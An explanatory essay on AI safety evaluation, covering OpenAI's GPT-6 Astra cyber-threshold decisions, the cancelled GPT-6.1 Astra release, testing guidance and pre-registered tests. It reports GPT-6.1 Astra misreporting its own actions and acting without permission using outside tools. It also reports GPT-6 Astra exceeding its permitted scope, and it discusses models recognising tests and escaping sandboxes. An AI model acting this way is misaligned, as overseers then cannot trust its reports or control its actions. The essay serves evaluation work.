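OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra show how the burden of proof affects what one evaluation can settle. The company's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention.

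OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

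OpenAI had not shown that Astra met the threshold, but it did not need to, because it treated an inconclusive result as a reason for precautions. Under this rule, weak evidence from a single round of tests is enough to act on, and a mistake mainly causes delay and extra security work. OpenAI had already taken this approach to its lower threshold. In December 2025, the company was assuming that new models could pose a High risk, according to *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg item (Coulton, 2025).

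The same principle can apply to training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful behaviour, while it ran smaller experiments to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, but did not name an alignment result that had settled the matter.

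By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how it checked one assumption behind that evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The flaws had become public only between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

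In further tests led by experts, Astra used previously unknown flaws to break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of a well-protected operating system. The threshold requires success against "many" such systems, so OpenAI had to assume that Astra's skill would carry over from these two targets to others. That assumption is reasonable when it leads to stronger safeguards. A developer would need a much better reason to generalise from two results if it were using them to show that a model was safe.

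Releasing Astra required a different claim, that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. No single test supported this. When OpenAI tested attempts to get past the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, refusals alone would not be enough, and OpenAI also relied on filters, monitoring and limits on who could use the model's most advanced abilities.

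### Failed tests and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results in internal tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to Jain, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

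OpenAI did not have to estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use to make this decision. If a new model must be at least as well aligned as the previous one, a clear decline in testing is enough to block it, provided the judge was right and the two models were tested under comparable conditions. Differences between the test and real use matter less here than they would after a pass, although they could still matter if they affected the two models differently.

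The comparison does not show that GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused severe harm, or that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is safe. GPT-6 Astra also exceeded its permitted scope in AISI's supply-chain simulation, so a model could match it and still be unreliable. The cancellation is also limited evidence of how OpenAI would act if an otherwise attractive product failed safety tests. thezvi reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

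OpenAI hopes to build future models by training the same base model further. If it gives each new candidate the same tests, a candidate may eventually pass by luck, or because training has taught it to handle those particular situations. A later pass would be stronger evidence if the evaluators also used new situations that test for the same two faults.

### What published rules and guidance ask for

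Frameworks and guidance generally call for developers to test a model more than once over its life. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a similar practice in other safety-critical industries, where engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

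OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, because a model that was safe in an isolated environment may not be safe with access to employees' files.

Legal definitions can affect which uses a developer assesses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that pose systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. Its risk assessments apply to models released externally, but only in some cases to those used internally.

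Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) tells evaluators to list the relevant topics and kinds of failure, then choose test cases from each. The cases should include harmless and malicious requests, direct and indirect wording, and different kinds of user. The test environment should reproduce the tools, filters and memory of the real system. Under this guidance, testing the invoice agent only on a single tidy folder on a practice computer would not be enough.

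Singapore AISI says much less about repetition. It warns that a model judge may give different verdicts on different runs, but does not say how often evaluators should repeat a test of the system itself. It also advises developers to fix any unacceptable failure and retest until they have resolved it. For rare failures, this works only if evaluators run the retest many times, because the system would probably pass a single retest even if the fix did nothing.

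Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report tests both with and without safeguards. To show why, they gave four models chemistry questions too mild to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
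| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The chemistry scores alone would make GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky. Someone who saw only the responses to dangerous requests would group o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although an attacker who got past o1's safeguards would gain more knowledge. These models are now old, and Bowen and colleagues describe the exercise as an illustration, not a formal safety evaluation.

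*Path to Astra* follows part of this advice by stating which results OpenAI obtained without the usual safeguards. The International Network also recommends this disclosure.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that studies of how much models help people include at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. They also want researchers to vary the participants' training, the tools around the model and the computing power it uses. A study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Most earlier studies had too few participants to meet that standard.

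OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends tracking whether a model recognises tests and setting levels of recognition that block further progress. It also recommends that developers repeatedly attack their own isolated environments using versions of the model from the training run itself, because a newer version may find an escape route that an earlier one missed. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

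### The case for a test agreed in advance

Systematic variation takes a lot of time and computation. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or more than 22,000 hours in total. Comparing trained with untrained users, and ordinary chatbots with specialised tools, would have required several more groups of similar size. AISI's ten attempts per model on The Last Ones can use up to a billion tokens. A developer that had to test every plausible condition before each release might never finish, or might test each condition too few times to learn anything.

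Keeping a test fixed also lets evaluators compare results. AISI knows that its limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do, but keeps it so that it can compare results from different years. If OpenAI had tested GPT-6.1 Astra only on new situations, it would have been harder to tell whether the model was worse than its predecessor or the situations were more difficult.

The strongest reason to agree on a test in advance is to prevent people from choosing a convenient result afterwards. Among participants who attended regularly in Hong's trial, 79.7% of those with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Someone who wanted to show that models are dangerous could have presented this as the main finding, while someone arguing the opposite could have cited virus production, where slightly fewer people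 with models than without reached an intermediate goal. Because the researchers registered the main outcome beforehand, readers know which result the trial was meant to provide.

Registration can still allow some changes. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial because the original had been unrealistic under the experimental conditions. They did this before learning which participants had used language models, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

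Tests agreed in advance can become less informative over time. Models may see the questions in training, as OpenAI suspected with ExploitBench, or become too good for the test to measure. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest short-format tasks every time, even under the token limit, so those tasks can no longer show whether a later model is better. A developer may also agree to a test that it expects its model to pass, which is why Goemans and colleagues recommend outside review of the tasks.

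Evaluators can also agree in advance on a plan that varies the conditions, as in the scaffolding study. Before any testing, the invoice company and its supplier could choose twelve combinations of conditions that cover every set of three from their list of ten, and run each combination nine times, for a total of 108 runs. They could also agree that a single changed file outside the folder would block the purchase. Neither side could later discard runs it disliked.
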